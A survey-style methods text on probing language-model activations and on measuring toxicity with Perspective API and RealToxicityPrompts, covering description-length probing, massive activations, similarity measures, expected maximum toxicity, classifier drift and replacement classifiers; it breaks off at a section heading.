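In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models, mostly versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, to predict the difficulty of 500 problems from each of several datasets. They trained probes at every layer and every token between the end of the problem and the start of the model's answer. They scored each probe by the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty in five-fold cross-validation, and reported the best combination of layer and token for each model.

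| Model | Best score, competition mathematics | Layer | Token, counted from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-70B | 0.884 | 38 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.880 | 61 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 0.878 | 74 | 1 |

All three models have 80 layers, and the best layer ranges from just before the middle to near the end. Comparing them all at layer 38 would favour the Llama-based model, which had its best score there. But the differences between the three best scores mean little, because the standard error of a correlation of 0.88 on 500 problems is about 0.01 and each score is the best of many attempts on the same data.

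Larger gaps are more credible. The best score for any model was 0.88 for mathematics competitions and 0.58 for school mathematics, a difference that selection can hardly explain. Lugoloobi and Russell point out that the difficulty ratings came from people's results for the competition problems and from language models' results for the school problems. Scores on the competition problems also rose with model size, from about 0.82 to 0.89. Part of this rise could be an artefact, since larger models usually have more layers to choose from. A rerun with the same number of candidate layers in each model would show how much.

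### Training data and description length

A model with wider activations gives a probe more weights to fit, so the probe needs more training texts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses only 100 examples, each with 8,192 numbers. The experimenters therefore penalized large weights and chose the strength of the penalty using only the training data. They also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what scores it produced by chance.

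A researcher can measure how quickly the probe learns instead of fixing one amount of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, frame this as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the activations and labels of n texts, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, she needs −log₂ p bits to send that label, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

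Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so they build one as they go, in what Voita and Titov call the online code:

1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block without a probe. With K possible labels, this costs log₂ K bits each.
2. Both train the same probe on that block, from the same random starting point.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, so each label costs −log₂ p bits.
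4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

The description length is the total number of bits. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts, two labels and two language models. The brackets show the probability that the probe typically gives the correct label.

| Block | Texts available for training | Bits, model A | Bits, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 texts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
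| Next 100 | 100 | 51.5 (0.70) | 86.2 (0.55) |
| Next 200 | 200 | 64.4 (0.80) | 124.3 (0.65) |
| Last 600 | 400 | 91.2 (0.90) | 91.2 (0.90) |
| Total | | 307 | 402 |

The label is easier to learn from model A's activations, although the probes predict equally well by the last block. A researcher who looked only at that block would miss the difference. Sending every label without a probe would take 1,000 bits.

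Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe as well as the labels. Its length is the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights plus the number needed to send the labels given those weights, so a more complicated probe takes more bits to send. The two codes gave similar results in their experiments, and the online code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe.

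They compared accuracy and description length on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's word vectors before any context, an MLP scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in 8 of the 10 probe settings they tried, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10. For the same MLP, the online description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. Replacing the trained weights above ELMo's trained word vectors with random ones lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but raised the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

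A probe's description length still depends on the model's width, because a probe on activation vectors with 8,192 entries has twice as many weights to learn from the early blocks of data as one on vectors with 4,096. A comparison between families therefore needs an untrained baseline for each model, or vectors of equal length.

### The metric

If 5% of the texts are toxic, a probe that labels every text harmless is 95% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic texts and on harmless texts, is 50%. Both measures depend on the cut-off between toxic and harmless, but AUROC does not, which helps when probes on different models produce scores on different scales.

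For continuous toxicity scores, an alternative to correlation is the size of the probe's errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea of selectivity to errors:

probe error reduction = 1 − error on real values / error on shuffled values

If a probe's average error is 0.08 on the real toxicity scores and 0.20 after shuffling them, the relative reduction in error is 0.6. A reduction of 0 would mean the probe did no better than with shuffled scores. A probe can have a high correlation and still have a large error. For example, a probe that ranks every text correctly but predicts half of each text's true toxicity has a rank correlation of 1 and a substantial error.

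### Width, depth and very large activations

One way to handle different widths is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions, say 256, before training the probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions in which the training activations vary most. However, it may discard the property of interest, such as toxicity, if that property lies in a direction with little variation.

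How much PCA discards also depends on the model family. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions accounted for 90 or even 95% of the variation. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, the variation was spread more evenly. A few very large activations appear to cause this difference. The largest activation was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A researcher who kept 256 dimensions from each model would therefore retain quite different information.

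*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features. A massive activation is a single huge value in one entry at one of very few tokens, while an outlier feature is an entry that is large at many tokens. The study found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were entries with massive activations.

*House of Cards* (2024) reports massive activations at the start-of-text token, when that token comes first, in every family it examined. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 have them at the first position whatever the token. Gemma 2's pattern differs from that of the other families. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model have almost the same pattern, so these activations complicate comparisons between families more than comparisons between two versions of one model.

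Averaging over tokens can turn such a value into a confound. The start token comes before everything else, so its vector is the same for every text. If one of its entries is 8,000, it adds 400 to the average for a 20-token text and 200 for a 40-token text. A probe could then use the text's length, which would raise its score if toxic comments tend to be short. Leaving the first position out of the average avoids this.

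Gemma 3's activation vectors also have a few entries far larger than those of comparable models, which can dominate measures based on the angle between vectors. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. With default settings, Gemma-3-12B was the only one of 16 models to score above the reference value on a measure of how much of its depth a network effectively uses. Controlling for the first position and vector length brought its score far below that value.

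Centring, which means subtracting the average activation from every vector, removes large values that are the same in all texts. Standardizing also divides each entry by its standard deviation. Both should use averages from the training texts only. A single massive value can inflate the standard deviation so much that dividing by it shrinks ordinary differences to almost nothing. For example, one value of 8,000 among 1,000 ordinary ones gives a standard deviation of about 250. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) clips extreme values at the 95th percentile and then scales every vector to the same length.

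For differences in depth, researchers number the layers from 0 to L − 1 and divide by L − 1, so that every model runs from 0 to 1. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, use this to compare the 6-layer Pythia-70M, the 12-layer GPT-2 and the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to tell whether two words were synonyms, opposites, a general term and a specific one (in either order), or unrelated. To summarize where a relation was easiest to decode, they computed a centre of mass, with a(l) as the probe's accuracy at layer l:

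centre of mass = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

Diera and Scherp then divided the centre of mass by L − 1. The result was near 0.5 for every relation in every model, while the single best layer varied a lot and had wide confidence intervals. The centre of mass is more stable because it uses all the layers, but it is also biased towards the middle. For example, a five-layer model might have accuracies of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on a task where chance is 0.5. The probe is at chance for the first two layers and most accurate at the last, yet the centre of mass is only 0.58. Subtracting chance from each accuracy first raises it to 0.84. In Diera and Scherp's data, the best layer beat the average layer by only 0.02 to 0.09, so a value near 0.5 was almost inevitable.

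A single number can also hide differences between parts of the network. Acharya and colleagues found that, in the first quarter of the layers, asking about a word raised probe accuracy by about the same amount in models of all sizes. The increase grew with model size only in later layers.

### Probe scores and similarity measures

It is also possible to compare two models' activations directly, without choosing a property or training a probe. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. With the centred activations of n texts as the rows of matrices X and Y, linear CKA is

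CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The two models need the same texts but not the same width.

CKA can be a very poor guide to whether probes will score similarly on two models. Suppose that texts vary independently in topic and toxicity, each coded as +1 or −1, with all combinations equally common. Model X's activations have two entries, 10 × topic and 1 × toxicity, while model Y's have only 10 × topic. Their CKA is 0.99995, but a toxicity probe is perfect on X and at chance on Y. A third model, Z, has the entries 10 × writing style and 1 × toxicity, where style is coded the same way and varies independently of topic and toxicity. The CKA of X and Z is 0.0001, although toxicity probes are perfect on both. CKA mostly reflects whatever varies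 most in the activations, which may have little to do with toxicity.

A probe score measures how well a researcher can recover toxicity from a model's activations, while CKA measures how similarly two models arrange a set of texts overall. Probes are the more direct measure for studying how differences in activations relate to differences in toxic output. CKA is useful for checking whether two models with the same probe score are otherwise alike.

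*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models from eight lineages using CKA. Its subtitle refers to models that "Agree on Representations but Disagree on Reasoning", so models with very similar representations may still answer differently.

Ordinary CKA is high even for unrelated activations when there are few texts and the vectors are wide. For 100 texts and vectors of 4,096 random entries in each model, it would be about 0.98. Debiased versions correct for this. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average share of each text's k closest neighbours that two models have in common.

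*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses both measures on words instead of texts, and compares only models from different families, because models in the same family share training data and tokenizers. It estimates the effect of size using a separate baseline for each pair of families, so that a family that happens to be both large and similar to others does not create a false trend. The results of these measures also depend on layer depth. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), three similarity measures gave conflicting results on how the differences between types of text changed from early to late layers, so the measure needs to be specified in any claim that two families become more alike with depth.

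## Scoring toxic text and separating its attributes

A researcher needs toxicity scores both for the texts used to train a toxicity probe and for the model outputs she compares with the probe. Waldis and colleagues took both sets of scores from Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, so the classifier's mistakes affect both sides of their comparison.

### RealToxicityPrompts

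The prompts in that study come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built to find out how readily language models continue ordinary text with something toxic. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used Perspective to score each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half, using the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt and keeping the second as an example of how a human continued it.

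RealToxicityPrompts split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, scored them separately, and called a prompt toxic if it scored above 0.5. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The language model receives only the prompt and generates up to 20 tokens.

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, generating 25 outputs per prompt. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic output ranged from 44% for CTRL in its Wikipedia setting to 60% for GPT-1. For 1,225 prompts, every model produced at least one output with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were harmless and contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

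In the human sentences, the scores of the two halves were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Gehman and colleagues concluded that toxicity is usually confined to one half of a sentence. Their sampling probably contributed to the low correlation. If a researcher picks a sentence because it is toxic as a whole, and its first half is harmless, the second half is very likely to be toxic. In an ordinary sample, where most sentences are harmless throughout, the correlation could well be higher. This matters because Waldis and colleagues use the human correlation as a baseline when they conclude that models copy the toxicity of their prompts more than people do.

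### How Perspective scores a text

Perspective takes a short text and scores it on several attributes. The main one is toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. In 2020, the scores came from a small neural network that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *Optimus* (2025), which presents a method for keeping chatbots from learning toxic language, describes Perspective as a multilingual model based on BERT.

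*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training data did not follow the public definition of toxicity. They could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it would make people leave the discussion, while the definition requires both. The classifier also takes only the text as input, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger.

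Gehman and colleagues treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct for such a dataset, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 5% of the texts under study are toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for this text then fall to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. The usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore corresponds to different probabilities in datasets with different shares of toxic text.

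Even a well-calibrated score measures how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, gives this as its main reason for not using Perspective. A mild insult that every reader would notice can score higher than a death threat that half of them would miss.

Gehman and colleagues also checked the scores against their own judgement. On 100 documents from the web, they agreed with Perspective's classification 88% of the time, and their ratings correlated with its scores at 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, the figures were 80% and 0.65. The samples are small, but chance alone would not easily produce this difference in correlation. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and it seems to be less reliable on the model-written text that researchers use it to score.

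### Expected maximum toxicity

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score among a model's outputs for one prompt, averaged over prompts:

EMT = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ t(i, j)

Here t(i, j) is the toxicity score of the j-th output for prompt i, and N is the number of prompts. Gehman and colleagues introduced this measure with k = 25 outputs per prompt. They also introduced the toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one output scoring above 0.5. A simpler measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all outputs scoring above 0.5.

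EMT and the toxicity probability both rise with the number of outputs, even for the same model. If a fraction p of a model's outputs is toxic and the outputs are independent, the probability that at least one of k outputs is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Outputs per prompt | 5% of outputs toxic | 1% of outputs toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The model in the middle column is five times as toxic per output, but by this measure it looks 4.6 times as toxic with 5 outputs and 1.6 times as toxic with 100. EMT also depends on the number of outputs. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its EMT was 0.44 with 25 outputs and 0.65 with 100.

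Gehman and colleagues' comparison of ways to make GPT-2 less toxic shows the difficulty. PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations while it writes, had the lowest toxicity probability on toxic prompts at 0.49, followed by further training on non-toxic text at 0.59. But PPLM was so slow that they sampled only 10 outputs per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods. If every output of a method had the same chance of being toxic, these figures would mean that 6.5% of PPLM's outputs were toxic, compared with 3.5% of the retrained model's. Real prompts differ a lot in how often they lead to toxic text, which makes the correction for the number of samples smaller, so it is uncertain which method was better.

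The way toxic outputs are distributed over prompts can affect the toxicity probability as much as the number of outputs does. A model that writes toxic text half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others has a toxic fraction of 5%, the same as the model in the table. But with 25 outputs per prompt, its toxicity probability is 0.10 instead of 0.72. The two measures can therefore rank two model families in opposite orders.

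EMT also can't be compared with the score of a single text. Waldis and colleagues report that the EMT of base models on toxic prompts was 0.28 higher than the score of the human continuation, and conclude that models amplify toxicity. But the human score comes from one continuation per prompt, while the model's comes from the worst of 25. If people and a model both wrote continuations with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, one human text would average 0.35 and the worst of 25 model outputs would average 0.67. The gap would be 0.32 even though their writing was equally toxic.

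A maximum is also sensitive to the classifier's errors. If Perspective wrongly gave a score above 0.5 to 2% of harmless outputs, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 0.40 over 25 outputs.

### Six attributes

A single toxicity score doesn't distinguish a swear word from a threat, so Waldis and colleagues used six of Perspective's attributes. They chose about 22,000 prompts whose scores did not differ significantly from those of the full dataset.

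| Attribute | Mean score of prompts | Correlation between prompt and human continuation |
|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Profanity | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Insult | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Identity attack | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Threat | 0.04 | 0.18 |

An identity attack targets people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. The right-hand column shows that people who start a sentence with a threat, an identity attack or sexual content are somewhat more likely to continue in the same way. It shows no such tendency for profanity or insults.

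General toxicity, profanity and insult correlate strongly with one another across prompts. The other three attributes correlate only weakly with the rest. The six attributes therefore don't provide six independent tests of whether a model's activations match its outputs.

### Word sensitivity

Some attributes depend on individual words and others on the whole text. To measure this, Waldis and colleagues scored each prompt, then scored every word in it separately, and computed the word sensitivity

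ζ = max t(w) − t(prompt)

where the maximum is over the words w in the prompt and all scores are for the same attribute. Suppose the profanity score of "It's damn easy" is 0.6, and the word "damn" alone scores 0.8. Then ζ is 0.2, because the other words soften the swear word. For the threat "You should watch your back tonight", no word might score above 0.05 on its own while the sentence scores 0.5. Then ζ is −0.45, and only the context makes the text a threat. (All these scores are invented.)

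On average, ζ was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit text, and around zero or negative for insult, identity attack and threat. The order makes sense, but the averages understate how much threats depend on context. No word can score below 0, so a prompt's ζ can't be lower than minus its own score. The average over all prompts therefore can't be lower than minus the mean score, which is −0.04 for threat. Most prompts contain no threat and contribute a value near zero. An average over only the prompts that score above 0.5 for the attribute would be more informative.

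The distinction between word-sensitive and contextual attributes is important for interpreting probes, because a probe can predict a word-sensitive attribute from the identity of a few words, which even untrained networks preserve. Waldis and colleagues found higher probe scores for word-sensitive attributes than for contextual ones such as threat.

### Overlapping attributes

When two attributes usually occur together, it is hard to tell which of them an outcome depends on. Suppose a researcher measures how toxic a model's outputs are for each of many prompts. The insult score and the profanity score of the prompt each have a correlation of 0.6 with this outcome, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation measures how closely insult follows the outcome among prompts with the same level of profanity. With x for insult, y for the outcome and z for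 profanity, it is

r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

This gives (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Profanity has the same partial correlation when insult is held constant. Either attribute alone explains 36% of the variation in the outcome, but both together explain only 40%, so most of what they explain is shared. No calculation on these three correlations can assign the shared part to one attribute.

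Partial correlations are also sensitive to errors in the scores. Suppose the outcome depends only on insult, with a correlation of 0.6, and profanity has a correlation of 0.8 with insult but no effect of its own. With perfect scores, the partial correlation of profanity would be zero. Now suppose that Perspective measures profanity perfectly but that its insult score has a correlation of only 0.8 with real insults. The outcome then has a correlation of 0.48 with both scores, and each has a partial correlation of 0.26, so profanity looks as important as insult. This kind of error is realistic because insults are presumably harder to recognize than swear words.

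Errors of this kind may be unavoidable, because people disagree about the categories. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Even when they all called a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for instance, a threat or an insult. Jigsaw's descriptions do little to settle such cases because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, they define each attribute in one sentence without explaining how it differs from the others or relates to toxicity in general.

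A more direct solution is to choose texts that score high on one attribute and low on the other, such as insults without profanity and profanity without insults. These texts are uncommon. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, only about 20% of texts, or about 4,500 out of 22,000 prompts, are above the median on one score and below it on the other. Real toxicity scores are bunched near zero, so there would probably be far fewer clear cases, and a researcher might have to write some of the texts.

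### Attributes with a narrow range

Rare attributes can also look weakly encoded because a correlation depends on how much the scores vary as well as on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.80 with the real scores, so that the real scores account for 64% of the variance in the predictions and error accounts for 36%. If the standard deviation of the real scores is halved while the probe's errors stay the same, the real scores' contribution to the variance falls to a quarter, from 64 to 16. The real scores now account for 16 out of 52, or 31%, and the correlation falls to √(16/52) ≈ 0.55.

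In general, if r is the original correlation and the standard deviation of the scores shrinks by a factor u, then the new correlation is

r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

Psychologists call this range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains that it makes ability tests look worse at predicting performance than they are, and that the effect grows as the range narrows. Reversing the formula gives an estimate of the correlation over a wider range. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, the standard corrections assume a linear relation with errors of constant size. Corrected values are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail.

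The prompts' threat scores have a mean of 0.04. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.20, and would reach it only if every prompt scored exactly 0 or 1, so the real value is probably much lower. A 2023 rescoring of the full dataset gave a standard deviation of 0.22 for general toxicity. A spread half as large is therefore plausible for threat, and this difference in spread alone could explain part of the difference between the two attributes' probe scores. One could check this by comparing the probes on a subset of prompts in which both attributes have the same spread.

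Range restriction is less of a problem when researchers compare model families using probes for prompt toxicity, because every model receives the same prompts, whereas outputs differ by model. If an instruction-tuned model rarely writes anything toxic, its output scores are close to zero, and a probe for output toxicity will get a lower correlation even if the activations encode toxicity as well as before. Waldis and colleagues found that probes for output toxicity did worse after instruction tuning, and a narrower range of scores might explain some of the decline.

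Splitting the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups has a similar effect. Each group covers only half the toxicity scale, so the correlation between prompt toxicity and output toxicity can be lower in both groups than across all prompts.

### What the classifier gets wrong

Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave toxic scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" only because they named an identity. Later studies in their review found that the classifier also gives high scores to African-American English, to slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and to replies that argue against hate speech. Gehman and colleagues warn that such classifiers rely too heavily on individual words.

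Perspective's reliance on words also leads it to miss toxicity that contains no offensive term. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognize only with background knowledge. *Toxic Bias* (2023), a study of German messages, cites an experiment in which replacing words with widely known antisemitic codes substantially lowered the score. Rearranging a sentence without changing its meaning can also change its score.

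Scores are not comparable between languages either. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective rates German as more toxic than other languages. Hartmann and colleagues mention an insult that scores 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Jigsaw has not documented who labelled its data or what most of the data were, so outsiders can measure these biases but not trace them to a cause.

Biases of this kind can create agreement between activations and outputs that has nothing to do with toxicity. If Perspective gives high scores to texts that mention gay people, a probe can predict the scores by detecting the mention, and a model that avoids the subject will get a low EMT. Comparing the probe scores with the EMT then partly means comparing two measurements of how models handle the word "gay". Perspective's tendency to underrate implicit toxicity might also favour instruction-tuned models. If training teaches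 a model to replace slurs with polite contempt, its scores will fall much further than its toxicity.

The classifier may also have influenced the models it scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and they report that Google and DeepMind have done this. A model trained on such data will tend to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including harmless text in African-American English. This avoidance lowers the toxicity scores that Perspective gives the model's outputs. A model family whose developer filtered the training data with Perspective therefore has an advantage over one whose developer used another filter, and part of that advantage comes from Perspective's mistakes.

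### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and comparing the results with those Gehman and colleagues published in 2020.

| | Published 2020 | Rescored 2023 |
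|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Mean score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Mean score of human continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Although the texts were identical, about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues give 49%. Waldis and colleagues report the same mean of 0.19 for their prompts, which suggests that their scores come from a later version of the classifier than the published scores.

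Pozzobon and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, which is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance varied by attribute: it was 0.189 for threat, 0.097 for general toxicity and 0.093 for profanity. If the new mean for threat is about 0.04, as in the data of Waldis and colleagues, the old mean must have been at least 0.15. Threat is therefore the rarest of the six attributes partly because of the classifier version, and conclusions about which attributes are rare or weakly encoded may depend on when the text was scored.

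The change affected some models' scores more than others, which altered the rankings. HELM, a benchmark whose maintainers add new models over time, contained 37 models when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored their outputs in April 2023. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, and 24 moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. HELM was only about six months old, but some of its older models had already been judged more strictly than its newest ones, whose scores were up to date.

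Mixing versions within a study causes a less obvious error. Researchers often score new outputs with the current classifier but use the published scores to divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. The toxic group then includes thousands of prompts that the current version scores as non-toxic. These prompts lead to milder outputs, so models look safer on toxic prompts than they would if the same version scored both prompts and outputs.

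### Replacing Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and says it won't help users migrate.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers to see how much research depends on Perspective. Eighteen criticize the classifier or its use. Researchers evaluated Perspective itself in 83 papers, usually as a baseline for other classifiers. They used it to evaluate language models in 61 papers, to study online discussions in 50 and to filter training data in 29. After the closure, nobody will be able to check these results by rescoring the texts with Perspective.

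Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a basis for comparison. But the archive has no scores for text that models haven't yet written. Waldis and colleagues collected 25 outputs for each of 22,000 prompts, and a study of that design requires 550,000 new scores for every model. From 2027 on, no one can add a new model family to the comparison by Waldis and colleagues on the original scale.

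Several replacements are possible, but none measures quite the same thing. Detoxify is an open classifier that anyone can download and keep, so its scores need not change. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and some of the same biases. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen categories, but the company can replace the model behind it without changing its name, as Jigsaw did.

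Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight language models that judge a text according to a written policy. A researcher can therefore define exactly what counts as a threat, but two studies with different policies use different measures, even if they use the same model.

A researcher can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* found that such ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for a small Gemma model. These correlations are higher than the 0.65 between Perspective scores and human judgement on GPT-2's outputs, but the texts and raters were different. If Gemma were used to score both its own outputs and those of its competitors, it might also judge its own family's style more leniently.

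Published accuracy figures don't show which replacement is best, because a paper's own method usually does well on the tests its authors choose, and definitions of toxicity differ between tests. *Optimus*, for example, reports F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic texts a classifier finds with the share of its flagged texts that are toxic. The average was 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's service and 90.3% for the paper's own classifiers, which are based on Llama 2.

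Replacements can also disagree about the direction of an effect. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), the safety classifiers Llama Guard and PolyGuard scored the same outputs, and their estimates of how much was toxic differed by 25 to 40 percentage points. Editing the models' attention layers improved the outputs by Llama Guard's scores but worsened them by PolyGuard's. The paper explains that PolyGuard also penalizes refusals and evasive answers, which the edit may have made more frequent. The choice of classifier could therefore determine whether a link between activations and outputs looks positive or negative.

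A researcher could score the archive's texts with a new classifier and fit a formula that predicts their existing Perspective scores from the new ones. This could work reasonably well for the average toxicity of similar texts, but it would work badly for EMT because converted scores vary less than real ones. If the two classifiers have a correlation of 0.8, scores from the best linear formula have only 80% of the spread of real Perspective scores, so the highest of 25 will usually be too low. The formula would also be fitted mostly to human-written text, while Perspective seems to make different errors on text from language models.

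It is safer to rescore all outputs with one fixed version of a classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for any comparison with earlier work, and advise treating results as outdated if the outputs are not available. Researchers can generate new outputs from OLMo, Llama and Mistral because the weights are public. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers with open weights.

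While Perspective is still running, researchers can also score a few thousand outputs from each model family with both Perspective and its replacement. If the relation between the two scores is the same for every family, earlier rankings of the families probably carry over. If it differs, researchers would need human ratings of the same outputs to tell which classifier misjudges which family.

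## Toxicity measured in outputs and activations together

Waldis and colleagues call their method aligned probing because it compares two measurements of the same texts. A model continues each of about 22,000 prompts 25 times, Perspective scores the prompts and the continuations, and linear probes predict those scores from the model's activations. Attributes that the activations encode more strongly, such as profanity, also appear more in the output, but models that encode the toxicity of their prompts more strongly write less toxic text.

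### Four probe set-ups

Waldis and colleagues compute two average activation vectors at every layer, one for the prompt and one for the continuation. A probe can use either vector to predict the toxicity of either the prompt or the continuation, which makes four set-ups.

| Set-up | Activations | Predicted score | Highest probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
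| Forward | Continuation | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Highest toxicity among the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The probe scores are correlations between predicted and actual toxicity, averaged over six attributes and six base models. For a prompt such as "The referee was a complete", an Input probe estimates the prompt's toxicity from the prompt's activations. A Forward probe estimates the prompt's toxicity from the activations at the model's continuation. A Backward probe predicts the toxicity of the worst continuation from the prompt's activations only.

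Each probe trains for 20 passes over its data, and the experimenters keep the version that does best on separate development texts. They repeat this with four divisions of the data and five random seeds, so every score is an average over 20 probes. The whole study took more than 100,000 training runs.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that models encode more about the toxicity of their prompts than about the toxicity of their own outputs. The fairest comparison is between Input and Output, because both predict a text's toxicity from its own activations. But people wrote the prompts and models wrote the continuations, and Perspective seems less reliable on model-written text. If its scores for the continuations contain more errors, those scores are harder to predict, whatever the activations encode.

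Chance also lowers the Backward score, because the highest score among 25 continuations varies from one batch to the next. If the highest scores from two batches correlated at 0.8 (an invented figure), even a probe that predicted each prompt's long-run average exactly would score only √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Sampling a second batch for a few hundred prompts would show how much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.67 comes from this variation.

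A Backward probe can also predict output toxicity better than chance by recovering only the prompt's toxicity, because toxic prompts tend to lead to toxic continuations. Among non-toxic prompts, for example, prompt toxicity had a correlation of 0.40 with the toxicity of the worst continuation. To show that the activations encode anything more about the continuation, a probe would have to predict output toxicity among prompts that are equally toxic.

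### Early layers have the highest scores

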